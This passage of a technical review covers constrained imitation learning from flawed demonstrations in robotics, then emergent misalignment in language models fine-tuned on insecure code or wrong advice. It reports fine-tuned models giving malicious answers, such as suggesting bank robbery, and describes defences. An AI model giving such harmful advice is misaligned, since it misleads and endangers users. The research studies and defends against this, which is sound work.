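Here $Q_{\hat c}$ is the predicted total of the learned cost and $s_0$ is a starting state. This has the same form as the earlier example of cloning drivers under a limit on running red lights.

The algorithm doesn't enforce the budget $b$, however. It adds the predicted cost to the cloning loss with a weight of

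$$\frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{average of }\exp\big(Q_{\hat c}(\text{recorded action})-Q_{\hat c}(\text{policy's action})\big)}$$

The weight equals $\bar\alpha$ if the policy's actions are as costly as the recorded ones. It rises to 2.7 times $\bar\alpha$ if the policy's actions cost one unit more and falls to 37% of $\bar\alpha$ if they cost one unit less. A designer can make the policy safer by raising $\bar\alpha$, but can't specify a 5% rate of red-light running. Adding a budget wouldn't make this possible, because the budget would limit the learned cost, whose scale is arbitrary.

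On the same six tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report costs comparable to those of a constrained method given the true rewards and costs, and nearly 2.8 times better than the best rival overall. The longer version, *OSIL* (2026), also replaces the learned cost with the true one. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and improved results on circling. On the other two tasks, the learned cost gave lower costs but also lower returns than the true cost did.

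OSIL was tested with smaller sets of bad recordings only on the circling task. Its performance declined gradually as the number of bad recordings fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but it still outperformed the rival methods. Reducing the unlabelled set from 673 recordings to 100 also worsened its performance.

### Wrong labels, mostly good recordings and missing harms

OSIL and SafeMIL only need the recordings marked as bad to be worse than the others on average, so a few wrong labels shouldn't matter much. How many they can tolerate depends on the data. In OSIL's walking task, the bad recordings had an average cost of 616 and the unlabelled ones 125, so harmless recordings could replace up to 80% of the bad set before its average fell below that of the unlabelled set. In the swimming task, where the averages were 155 and 110, the limit is 29%. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL is robust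 when some recordings marked as bad don't have a high cost.

Consistent mislabelling, such as marking every recording with hard braking as bad, is more dangerous because extra labels only reinforce it. ContraDICE is also vulnerable to errors in the good set. If that set contained only one recording and its label were wrong, the learner would imitate entirely the wrong behaviour. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels.

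Recordings that are bad for only a moment cause another problem. To save computation, SafeMIL trains on random segments of five or ten steps, and a segment from a bad recording may contain nothing bad. SafeMIL argues that bags from bad recordings will still have higher costs on average. That is reasonable in its tests, where the bad recordings had average costs of between 88 and 325. But suppose a driver runs one red light in a trip of 2,400 steps. A ten-step segment includes that moment about once in 240 draws, so 58% of bags of 128 segments from such trips would contain no violation. Longer segments would help, as would asking the labeller to mark roughly when the harm occurred.

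With few bad recordings, a method can also penalise behaviour that is common among bad drivers only by coincidence. Suppose good drivers use the left and right lanes equally, while nine of the ten bad drivers happen to use the left lane. With $\alpha=0.5$, the contrastive formula would make the policy drive on the left only 10% of the time, although the lane has nothing to do with the accidents. A larger sample of bad drivers would probably correct this, as would comparing good and bad drivers in the same lane.

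Careful labelling cannot reveal a harm that nobody recorded. If one accident in 50 involves a cyclist, a set of 50 bad recordings has a 36% chance of containing no such accident, and a set of five has a 90% chance. A cost network trained on a set without one still assigns a value to situations with cyclists, but that value is a guess. OSIL and SafeMIL partly compensate by cloning, which keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour.

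The opposite approach is to treat everything undemonstrated as suspect. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present SafeQIL, which needs no bad examples. It learns from safe demonstrations with visible rewards, and also practises in the environment. Its objective is to maximise the total value $Q$ of the demonstrated steps, subject to

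$$Q(s,a)\ \lesssim\ \min_{(s',a')\ \text{demonstrated}}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{for every undemonstrated state } s$$

where the inequality only has to hold in expectation. In practice, SafeQIL finds the demonstrated state closest to the learner's and uses the value of the step taken there as a cap. Suppose that step earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 8. With $\gamma=0.99$, the cap is 8.92. If the learner estimates that an undemonstrated shortcut is worth 12, training pulls the estimate down towards 8.92. The learner also gets a safety penalty in place of the task's reward while it is in states that look unlike the demonstrations, so it has a reason to return to familiar ones.

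This covers harms that nobody recorded, but it also discourages harmless shortcuts. The supporting proof assumes that no policy can do better than the demonstrator from a demonstrated state, which is false if the demonstrator took a detour. SafeQIL also assumes that every demonstration is safe, so if a demonstrator ran a red light, the method would treat that as safe and try to raise its value.

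## Limiting how closely the policy must follow the demonstrator

Methods such as SafeQIL keep the learner close to the demonstrator throughout training. A reinforcement learner needs that guidance mainly at the start, before it has received any reward, and later the same guidance can limit how much it improves. A constraint can let the learner use the guidance early and depart from it later, if it limits the policy's distance from the demonstrator instead of the expected harm.

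### Why a permanent imitation bonus is a problem

Many methods give the learner a bonus for resembling the demonstrator, or equivalently a penalty for departing from them:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$$

Here $D$ is a divergence between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

Suppose 80% of operators take a detour that hangs the wrench in 30 seconds, and 20% take a direct route that needs 15. Neither route does any harm, and under the discounted reward used earlier the returns are 0.55 and 0.74. For a single choice like this, with the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the best policy under the penalty is

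$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_E(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

where $r(a)$ is the return from route $a$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy takes the direct route 27% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it does so 63% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.05$, 92%. More practice doesn't change these figures, because they are the optimum of the objective. Only a weight of zero makes the direct route certain, and then the demonstrations give no help at all.

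Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, raise two theoretical objections to such penalties. First, the best policy for the task is usually not the optimum of the combined objective. No small change to that policy raises the return, but a small change towards an imperfect demonstrator usually reduces the penalty, so training settles on a worse policy. Second, the penalty affects every update, so it keeps pulling the policy back towards the demonstrator even after the policy has learned all it can from the demonstrations, and nothing guarantees that training converges to a solution of the original task.

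They turn the penalty into a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)\le d$$

where $\rho$ describes how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. While the policy is within the limit, the multiplier on this constraint is zero and only the reward affects training. In the example of the two routes, a policy that always goes direct has a divergence of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, from the operators. Any limit of at least 1.61 allows it. A limit of 0.5 doesn't, and the best policy within that limit goes direct only 66% of the time, so a tight constraint causes the same kind of bias as a penalty.

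Jing and colleagues prove that some finite limit always includes the best policy. They measure distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity between the learner's and demonstrator's steps with the similarity within each set. The result is weaker than it may seem because this distance has a maximum value, and any limit above that value includes the best policy only by including every policy. The proof gives no way to find a limit that is both wide enough and useful.

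Instead of searching for a suitable limit, the method starts with a tight one and multiplies it by $1+\epsilon$ after every update. With $\epsilon = 0.002$, one of the values tested, the limit grows about sevenfold in 1,000 updates. Each update works like one in Constrained Policy Optimization, with distance from the demonstrator in place of cost. If no policy reachable in one update meets the limit, the update only moves the policy closer to the demonstrator. An untrained policy is usually far outside the limit, so training begins with imitation and later starts to increase reward.

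Limiting a policy's distance from the demonstrator differs from limiting the harm it does. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Mimicry Constraint Policy Optimization*, an earlier workshop version, point out that the distance limit isn't one of the cost constraints studied in constrained Markov decision processes. A collision has a cost of 1 whichever policy causes it, but the distance from a demonstrator depends on everything the policy does, so it can't be expressed as a fixed cost for each step.

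The experiments used six simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as a point for moving a certain distance. For each task, the learner had one recording of a partly trained agent. On the hardest task, with a four-legged robot, the demonstration scored 1,942 under the original, more detailed reward. The constrained method scored 2,646, pure imitation scored 968, and the best of four other methods that combined demonstrations with reward scored −69. On an easy task, driving a car out of a valley, the constrained method did about as well as the other methods.

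One of those competing methods reduced its penalty over time, which helped on some tasks but still left a large gap. Jing and colleagues also tried fixed limits from one millionth to 1 on a simulated running robot. With the widest limits, the demonstration had almost no effect, while limits that were too tight lowered the final return. A limit that widened during training did better overall than a fixed one. The evidence comes only from artificial demonstrators.

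### Replacing the demonstrator during training

Another way to keep guidance from becoming a burden is to change whom the learner has to follow. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, begin with a bound on how much a learner can improve while it stays close to its demonstrator. If the reward depends only on the state and a task has $H$ steps, then

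$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)|\le \max_s|r(s)|\,\sqrt{2H\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)}$$

where $J$ is now the average reward per step and the divergence is averaged over the states the learner visits. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference can never exceed 1 anyway, so in a task of 300 steps the bound is informative only for divergences below about 0.0017. It shows that a very strong penalty leaves no room for improvement, but says little about the penalties people actually use.

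The IRPO paper reports results for policies cloned from imperfect demonstrations, then trained further with reinforcement learning under a fixed penalty for departing from the clone. The last row of the table gives the results of IRPO, the paper's own method.

| Penalty weight | Running robot, return | Hopping robot, return | Arm reaching a target, return | Aircraft control, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
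| Clone only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36% |
| 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38% |
| IRPO, second round | 7,678 | 3,045 | −5.3 | 54% |

A strong penalty kept the reaching arm and the aircraft near the clone's level of performance. When the penalty was too weak, the hopping robot performed worse than the clone, and the aircraft's success rate fell to 27% at a weight of 0.0001. The best weight differed by a factor of about 100 between tasks, so a designer would have to search for it for each task.

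IRPO repeats this process. After reinforcement learning, the improved policy generates new demonstrations, which replace worse ones for the same goal or cover goals that had none. A new policy cloned from this improved set becomes the reference for the next round. On the aircraft task, the best penalty weight was 0.001 in the first round and 0.1 in later rounds, which would make sense if staying close to a better demonstrator is more useful. Starting the next round from the new demonstrations also worked better than continuing from the improved policy.

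Gong and colleagues report that IRPO outperformed fixed penalties, shrinking penalties and a reference that gradually follows the learner. However, the fixed penalty in that comparison had a weight of 0.1 for the first three tasks, and on the reaching task a weight of 0.01 would have beaten IRPO. When they used 613 recordings of people flying the simulated aircraft, success rose from 29% in the first round to 36% in the second, compared with 38% to 54% for 10,184 recordings from an automatic controller.

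In *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues update the reference policy continuously. Their method, HYPO, trains two policies, a learner and a "guider" that serves as the reference. Only the learner acts in the environment, and it is penalised for its KL divergence from the guider, with a weight that decreases during training. The guider first clones the demonstrator. A classifier estimates whether each step came from the demonstrations or from the learner, and as the learner's steps become harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's, the guider's training data shifts towards the learner's own experience.

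HYPO outperformed the methods it was compared with on four simulated robots and came close to the best achievable performance in a football game and a drone simulator. The number and quality of the demonstrations had little effect on its results, but all the demonstrations came from partly trained agents rather than people. Because the guider follows the learner, it will also copy any bad habit that doesn't lower the learner's return, and then discourage the learner from dropping it. These tests weren't designed to reveal that problem.

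### Imitation subject to a minimum return

Sometimes the demonstrator's manner is worth more than extra reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Reward-Constrained Behavior Cloning*, give the example of a self-driving car that earns reward for speed and learns to brake suddenly and steer in jerks, which human drivers avoid. They therefore reverse the roles of reward and imitation:

$$\min_\pi\ D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge \hat R$$

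The policy imitates the demonstrator as closely as it can, subject to the constraint that its return is at least $\hat R$. The multiplier now applies to the return, rising when the return is below $\hat R$ and falling when it is above.

In a small grid world, the agent could pass through either of two doors in a wall and finish at a goal worth 100 points or one worth 50. The demonstration went through the lower door to the 50-point goal. When required to score at least 60 or 80 points, the policy also used the lower door but continued to the 100-point goal. When the minimum was 40, it followed the demonstration to the 50-point goal. In a racing simulator, the method learned smooth steering from a demonstration and drove only slightly slower than a policy trained for reward alone. Wang and colleagues also tested the more usual approach of maximising return within a limit on imitation error,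 and found that the resulting policy still made several rapid steering changes.

This arrangement preserves every fault of the demonstrator that still lets the policy reach the minimum return. If the minimum for hanging the wrench is 0.5, the policy can copy a 30-second detour, which returns 0.55. A minimum of 0.7 would force the arm to finish in about 18 seconds, but neither minimum would stop the arm from denting the frame. The method suits demonstrators who are slow or unambitious but have good habits.

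### A separate limit for each state

All these methods measure how far the policy differs from the demonstrator over the whole task. But an operator may grasp a wrench perfectly and then fumble when hanging it on a hook, so the policy should follow them more closely at some moments than at others. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, published in December 2025, proposes SiLRI, which sets a separate limit for each state, based on how much people's actions vary there.

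The researchers fitted a normal distribution to 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a Chinese knot, a soft decorative knot, on a small hook. The operators' actions were similar when they picked up the knot and varied widely when they tried to get it onto the hook. The paper takes the variation as a sign that people are unsure what to do and that reward is a better guide there. Its constraint is

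$$\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert\le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action, $\beta(s)$ the average human action, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ the spread of human actions and $\kappa$ a constant.

A person can't be asked for several actions in every state, so a neural network estimates $\beta$ and $\sigma_\beta$ from the demonstrations and interventions. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward $Q$ of each action. A third is the policy, and a fourth outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. Training the policy minimises

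$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Big[-Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

When $\lambda(s)$ is large, the policy mostly imitates. When it is close to zero, the policy takes whichever action the critic values most. The multiplier network minimises

$$-\lambda(s)\Big(\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2-\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)-c\Big)$$

so $\lambda(s)$ rises while the expression in brackets is positive and falls while it is negative. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 6, the number of directions in which the arm can move or turn, and $c$ to 0.1.

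The robot's commands range from −1 to 1 in each direction. Suppose the policy's command differs from the average human command by 0.6 in one direction, so the squared distance is 0.36. If the human spread is 0.02, the limit is $6\times0.02+0.1=0.22$, and the multiplier rises because the squared distance exceeds the limit. If the spread is 0.1, the limit is 0.7, so the squared distance is within it and the multiplier falls.

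The constant $c$ lets the policy differ from the demonstrator even where people always do the same thing. A squared distance of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.32 in one direction, almost a third of the largest possible command. The limit used in training is also looser than the paper's theory suggests. The derivation in an appendix starts from a limit on KL divergence, but its last step replaces a quantity with its maximum where only the minimum would be valid. The proof is easy to repair, and the repaired version limits the squared distance to a multiple of $\sigma_\beta^2$. With a multiple of 6 and a spread of 0.1, this limit would be 0.06 instead of 0.7.

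In practice, the imitation term doesn't vanish. On the cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1, then fell and settled at about 0.3. If the critic's estimate falls off as the squared distance from the best action, then in a state with a multiplier of 0.3, the policy's action lies $0.3/1.3$, or 23%, of the way from the best action to the human one. Many states could have multipliers near zero, with a few high ones raising the average. The multiplier network also learns 100 times more slowly than the others, so some of the remaining weight may be left over from early training.

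### Tests on real robots

The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. The arms moved a piece of bread, picked up a spoon, folded a rag, opened a cabinet, closed a bin, pushed a T-shaped block, hung a Chinese knot and plugged in a USB connector. An operator gave 20 demonstrations of each task, then supervised 40 to 65 minutes of training and took over when necessary. The robot earned 10 points for finishing the task and lost 0.05 points for each step that did not finish it.

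SiLRI opened the cabinet in about 90% of attempts after 15 minutes. Two other reinforcement-learning methods, ConRFT and HIL-SERL, needed 10 to 20 minutes longer. ConRFT gives imitation a fixed weight of 0.5 during this stage, while HIL-SERL has no imitation term. SiLRI also inserted the USB connector and closed the bin in fewer steps than the human demonstrators took.

The clearest result was on the Chinese knot task, where operators often took a long time to get the knot onto the hook. HG-DAgger, which only imitates, learned quickly at first but fell to a 40% success rate as it trained on more of their clumsy corrections. SiLRI reached a stable 100% after 60 minutes. Each finished policy then made 15 attempts at each of four tasks, and 15 more in which a researcher moved the object during the attempt. Each cell gives the success rates without and with this disturbance.

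| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93%, 7% | 93%, 33% | 100%, 47% | 100%, 93% |
| Pushing a block | 53%, 27% | 27%, 20% | 47%, 27% | 67%, 47% |
| Hanging a knot | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87%, 27% | 47%, 27% | 87%, 60% | 87%, 80% |

With 15 attempts, a difference such as 67% against 53% is only two successes, but the advantage on the knot is too large to come from chance variation in the test attempts. When the researchers moved the knot, SiLRI usually failed because it didn't close the gripper. A separate policy controlled the gripper by plain imitation, so neither the constraint nor the reward affected that action.

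The researchers removed parts of the method on the bin task. Performance dropped sharply without reward. Without imitation, the policy ended up about as good as with the full method but took about 13 minutes longer. With a fixed multiplier of 0.5, the robot completed the task on its own after 10 minutes, as quickly as with the learned multiplier, but its performance then declined as more poor interventions entered the data.

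The learned multiplier started high and ended lower, which supports the argument against a permanent bonus. This doesn't show that each state needs its own limit, because the experiments didn't include a single multiplier for all states or a weight that simply shrinks over time. A schedule with the same shape might have done as well.

The SiLRI paper also compares a skilled operator, who took 99 steps per successful attempt on the block-pushing task, with an unskilled one, who took 125. Each supervised one training run with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger. SiLRI succeeded in about 74% of attempts between 50 and 60 minutes, averaged over the two operators. HG-DAgger reached 63% at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval extending down to 40%. The paper concludes that SiLRI depends less on the operator's skill, but two operators with one run per method are too few to distinguish the effect of skill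 from chance. The step counts also measure only how efficient the operators were, not how careful they were.

### When consistent people are wrong

SiLRI's limit depends on the premise that people are inconsistent where their guidance is poor. This holds for slips and difficult movements, where the critic can learn something better than the average of several clumsy attempts. The limit can also help when people disagree without being wrong. If they pass the hook on different sides, the wide spread in their actions lets the policy choose either side instead of the average route between them. The policy then has less guidance and must learn a good route from reward.

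The premise fails when everyone makes the same mistake. In the earlier numerical example, suppose the right command is 0.6 away from the operators' average. If their spread is 0.1, the limit allows the full correction. If they all make the same error and their spread is only 0.02, the policy can move at most $\sqrt{0.22}$, or 0.47, away from them. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy exceeds that limit, so the constraint preserves part of the mistake even though the critic may have identified the right command. The damage is limited because $c$ always lets the policy correct errors of up to 0.32.

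Practice may make the policy follow bad movements more closely. An experienced operator tends to repeat movements exactly, so a dangerous habit sets a tighter limit in their demonstrations than in those of a beginner who sometimes avoids it by accident. A constant offset in a joint also leaves the limit tight around the wrong movement, because it adds no spread to the demonstrations.

A small spread can also come from a lack of data. If only one recording reaches a state, the network has only one action to learn from there and may estimate a very small spread. The researchers noticed that the estimated spread could become extremely small during training, so they slowed updates to the human model to prevent this. In states that only the robot has visited, both the average human action and its spread are guesses.

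The experiments provide little evidence about shared errors, because the poor interventions were mostly slow and hesitant, which is the kind of fault the method can detect. To test shared errors directly, researchers could have several operators make the same deliberate mistake, such as approaching the hook at an angle that scrapes the frame, and measure how long a policy trained with SiLRI keeps repeating it.

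### Adding an event cost

If the shared mistake causes a detectable event, a separate cost could identify it regardless of how consistently people make it. The problem would then be to maximise return with a budget $b$ for the event and a limit on distance in every state:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b,\qquad \lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)+c$$

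Simply adding the cost constraint can make the problem impossible to solve. Suppose every driver accelerates through a red light with a command of about 0.6 and a spread of 0.02, while stopping takes a braking command of −0.5. The squared distance between the two commands is 1.21, far above the limit of 0.22. If the budget for running the light is 5%, no policy satisfies both constraints. Both multipliers then keep rising, and what the car does depends on which rises faster.

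One of the constraints therefore has to give way. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, combine a cost budget with a limit on distance and give priority to the budget. Their method, SPACE, learns from a baseline policy that may itself break the budget. Each update has three steps:

1. Change the policy to raise the return.
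2. Move it to the nearest policy within the allowed distance of the baseline.
3. Move the result to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost budget.

The budget is applied last, so it overrides the baseline when the two conflict. The allowed distance from the baseline starts small and grows whenever the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the previous update. The increase is proportional to the square of the gap between the current cost and the budget. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes it possible to satisfy both constraints, although the best policy may still lie outside the allowed distance.

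The researchers tested SPACE on two simulated robots, two traffic-control problems and a car-racing game. One baseline for the robots pursued reward and exceeded the cost budget. SPACE still kept within the budget, and at first it learned faster from this baseline than from a cautious one. Later in training, the cautious baseline was more helpful. Keeping the allowed distance from the baseline fixed lowered returns. In the circle-running task, the adjustable version earned 2.3 times as much reward as the fixed one.

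In the racing game, the baseline came from recordings of a human player and scored only about 5 points, too few to solve the task. The car was allowed to brake at most five times. SPACE learned to drive much better than the baseline within that limit, and its policy first moved closer to the human's, then further away. On the racing and traffic tasks, it was the only method compared that met the cost limit every time. This is some of the best evidence that a learner can use a poor human demonstrator and a cost constraint together, although overusing the brakes is a milder and more frequent fault than a collision.

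SPACE has a single limit for the whole task, so widening it because drivers run red lights also loosens the guidance from their good lane-keeping. Neither paper tests a combination of the two methods, but one could keep SiLRI's separate limits and widen a limit only where the usual human action has a high predicted cost. At a red light, the predicted cost of accelerating would be high, so the learner would be free to brake, while on an open road it would still follow the drivers closely.

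Such a predictor might be easier to train for shared mistakes than for rare ones. If every demonstration includes a dent, the recordings contain many examples of the movement that causes it but none of avoiding it, so the learner still has to find a safe alternative by practising.

The cost would also have to come from something other than the operator's judgement, such as a sensor on the frame that registers a dent whoever causes it. A cost for each human takeover would not penalise this mistake, because an operator who always scrapes the frame has no reason to intervene when the robot does the same. If the shared fault is only a detour, there is no event to detect. Widening the limit over time, as Jing and colleagues do, would be more useful than adding a cost in that case, because the lost time already lowers the return.

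## Flawed examples in language-model fine-tuning

Flawed demonstrations also affect language models. Developers often adapt a language model to a new task by supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on example answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describe this as behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and each example answer is a demonstration. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that fine-tuning matches the distribution of whole answers and pushes the model to cover everything in the data. As with a robot arm, a perfect clone therefore repeats mistakes as often as they occur in the examples.

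Robotics demonstrations usually come from people, but in most experiments on flawed fine-tuning data, another language model wrote the bad answers on request. The most alarming results come from these model-written answers, and researchers haven't reliably reproduced them with human-written ones.

### Misbehaviour outside the trained task

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with model-written code containing a security hole. The models then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

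Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, with three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, while the correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

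The effect also occurs in smaller, open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of them on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers on the same subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on 168 prompts for models trained on medical, financial and sports data.

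Imitation theory treats a clone's behaviour in undemonstrated states as arbitrary, so it doesn't predict that the behaviour here is consistently bad. Wang and colleagues attribute the bad behaviour to what the model learned before fine-tuning. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, they found a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers makes a malicious character more likely because that is an easy way to predict those answers. This also changes how the model answers everything else.

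### Human-written mistakes

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people. It included 6,000 functions from public code that had security holes, about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions, and about 1,900 questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. Once the researchers excluded models that had become too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

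The excluded models did produce misaligned answers, but those trained on correct human data produced almost as many as those trained on flawed data, and the "toxic persona" feature showed little activation. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the human datasets, incoherence and misalignment fell. This suggests that the unfamiliar style of human text disrupted the model, whether or not the text was correct.

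The mathematics data are the most useful comparison, because model-written wrong answers in that subject did cause emergent misalignment. People's wrong answers are probably honest attempts that fail in different ways, whereas the synthetic ones came from a model told to be wrong every time. The synthetic errors would then be much more systematic than the random errors in the noisy-expert theorem. Vetter and colleagues found a similar contrast with other material. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing.

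Neither study rules out emergent misalignment from human mistakes. Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human data might still cause it.

### How much incorrect data it takes

Because real datasets are rarely wrong throughout, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect model-written answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with coding data it appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the data was incorrect, although the test prompts did not yet reveal any misalignment.

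Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a larger version of this experiment in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples per model. The table shows some of their results for code and finance. The questions were unrelated to the training subject, and answers count as "malicious" if a model judge rated them 4 or 5 out of 5 for evil.

| Incorrect training data | Code: poor or dangerous code | Code: malicious answers | Finance, obvious errors: malicious answers | Finance, subtle errors: malicious answers |
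|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 0% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 0% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

The paper's figures show no malicious answers until 75% of the data is wrong. With 10% incorrect code, the model did no worse at coding than the original GPT-4o, which gave poor or dangerous code 4% of the time. The paper nevertheless concludes that even 10% incorrect data dramatically reduces safety. Two of the three authors work for a data vendor, which stands to benefit if customers worry about data quality. The health results are also unreliable, because the table of malicious answers for health repeats the finance figures exactly.

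The testing method may explain why Ouyang and colleagues found a higher threshold for health advice than Wang and colleagues did. Ouyang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so the models always chose the most probable next token. As with the robot policy that takes the most common action, this hides less common mistakes. A model that would give a malicious answer one time in ten under ordinary sampling could give none at temperature 0.

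### Disputes about the effect

Researchers can repeatedly induce emergent misalignment but disagree about how robust it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Wang and colleagues had found that fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost completely realigned a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports nearly immediate recovery in initial experiments, but attributes most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

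Flawed examples may not be necessary to produce misalignment either. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, close to the 4.0% that another study found for a small model trained on insecure code. So unusual training data in general could produce a rate of a few per cent, although this can't easily explain the rates of 20% or more after training on bad advice.

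The measurements also depend on a model judge. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that results change with the judge and the thresholds, and that damage to a model's general abilities can look like misalignment. It also shows that models with the same misalignment rate on the standard eight questions can misbehave in different ways.

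### Penalising distance from the original model

One remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the version that existed before fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{KL}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta_0$ the original. This is the Lagrangian of a divergence constraint, but with the multiplier fixed at 0.1 instead of adjusted to meet a limit. The penalties in the robotics studies usually kept the learner close to a flawed demonstrator. This one keeps it close to a well-behaved policy that hasn't seen the flawed demonstrations.

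Kaczér and colleagues compared this penalty with other defences on four model-written datasets of 5,400 training examples each. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to general questions that were misaligned. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flawed answers, no defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
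| Divergence penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5% good examples, chosen at random | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% good examples, selected | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment on every dataset. But it penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it may also stop the model from learning its intended task. To test this, the researchers made algebra exercises in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%.

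That task was an extreme case. On questions in Faroese, a language the model could barely use, the penalised model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. How much the penalty impairs learning therefore depends on how much the new task conflicts with what the model already does. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that a little further training without the penalty can bring the misalignment back.

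### Mixing in good examples

Adding good examples to the flawed data lengthens training but doesn't restrict what the model can learn. Kaczér and colleagues added 5%, or 270 examples, from a general collection of safe answers, and the model still learned the swapped algebra.

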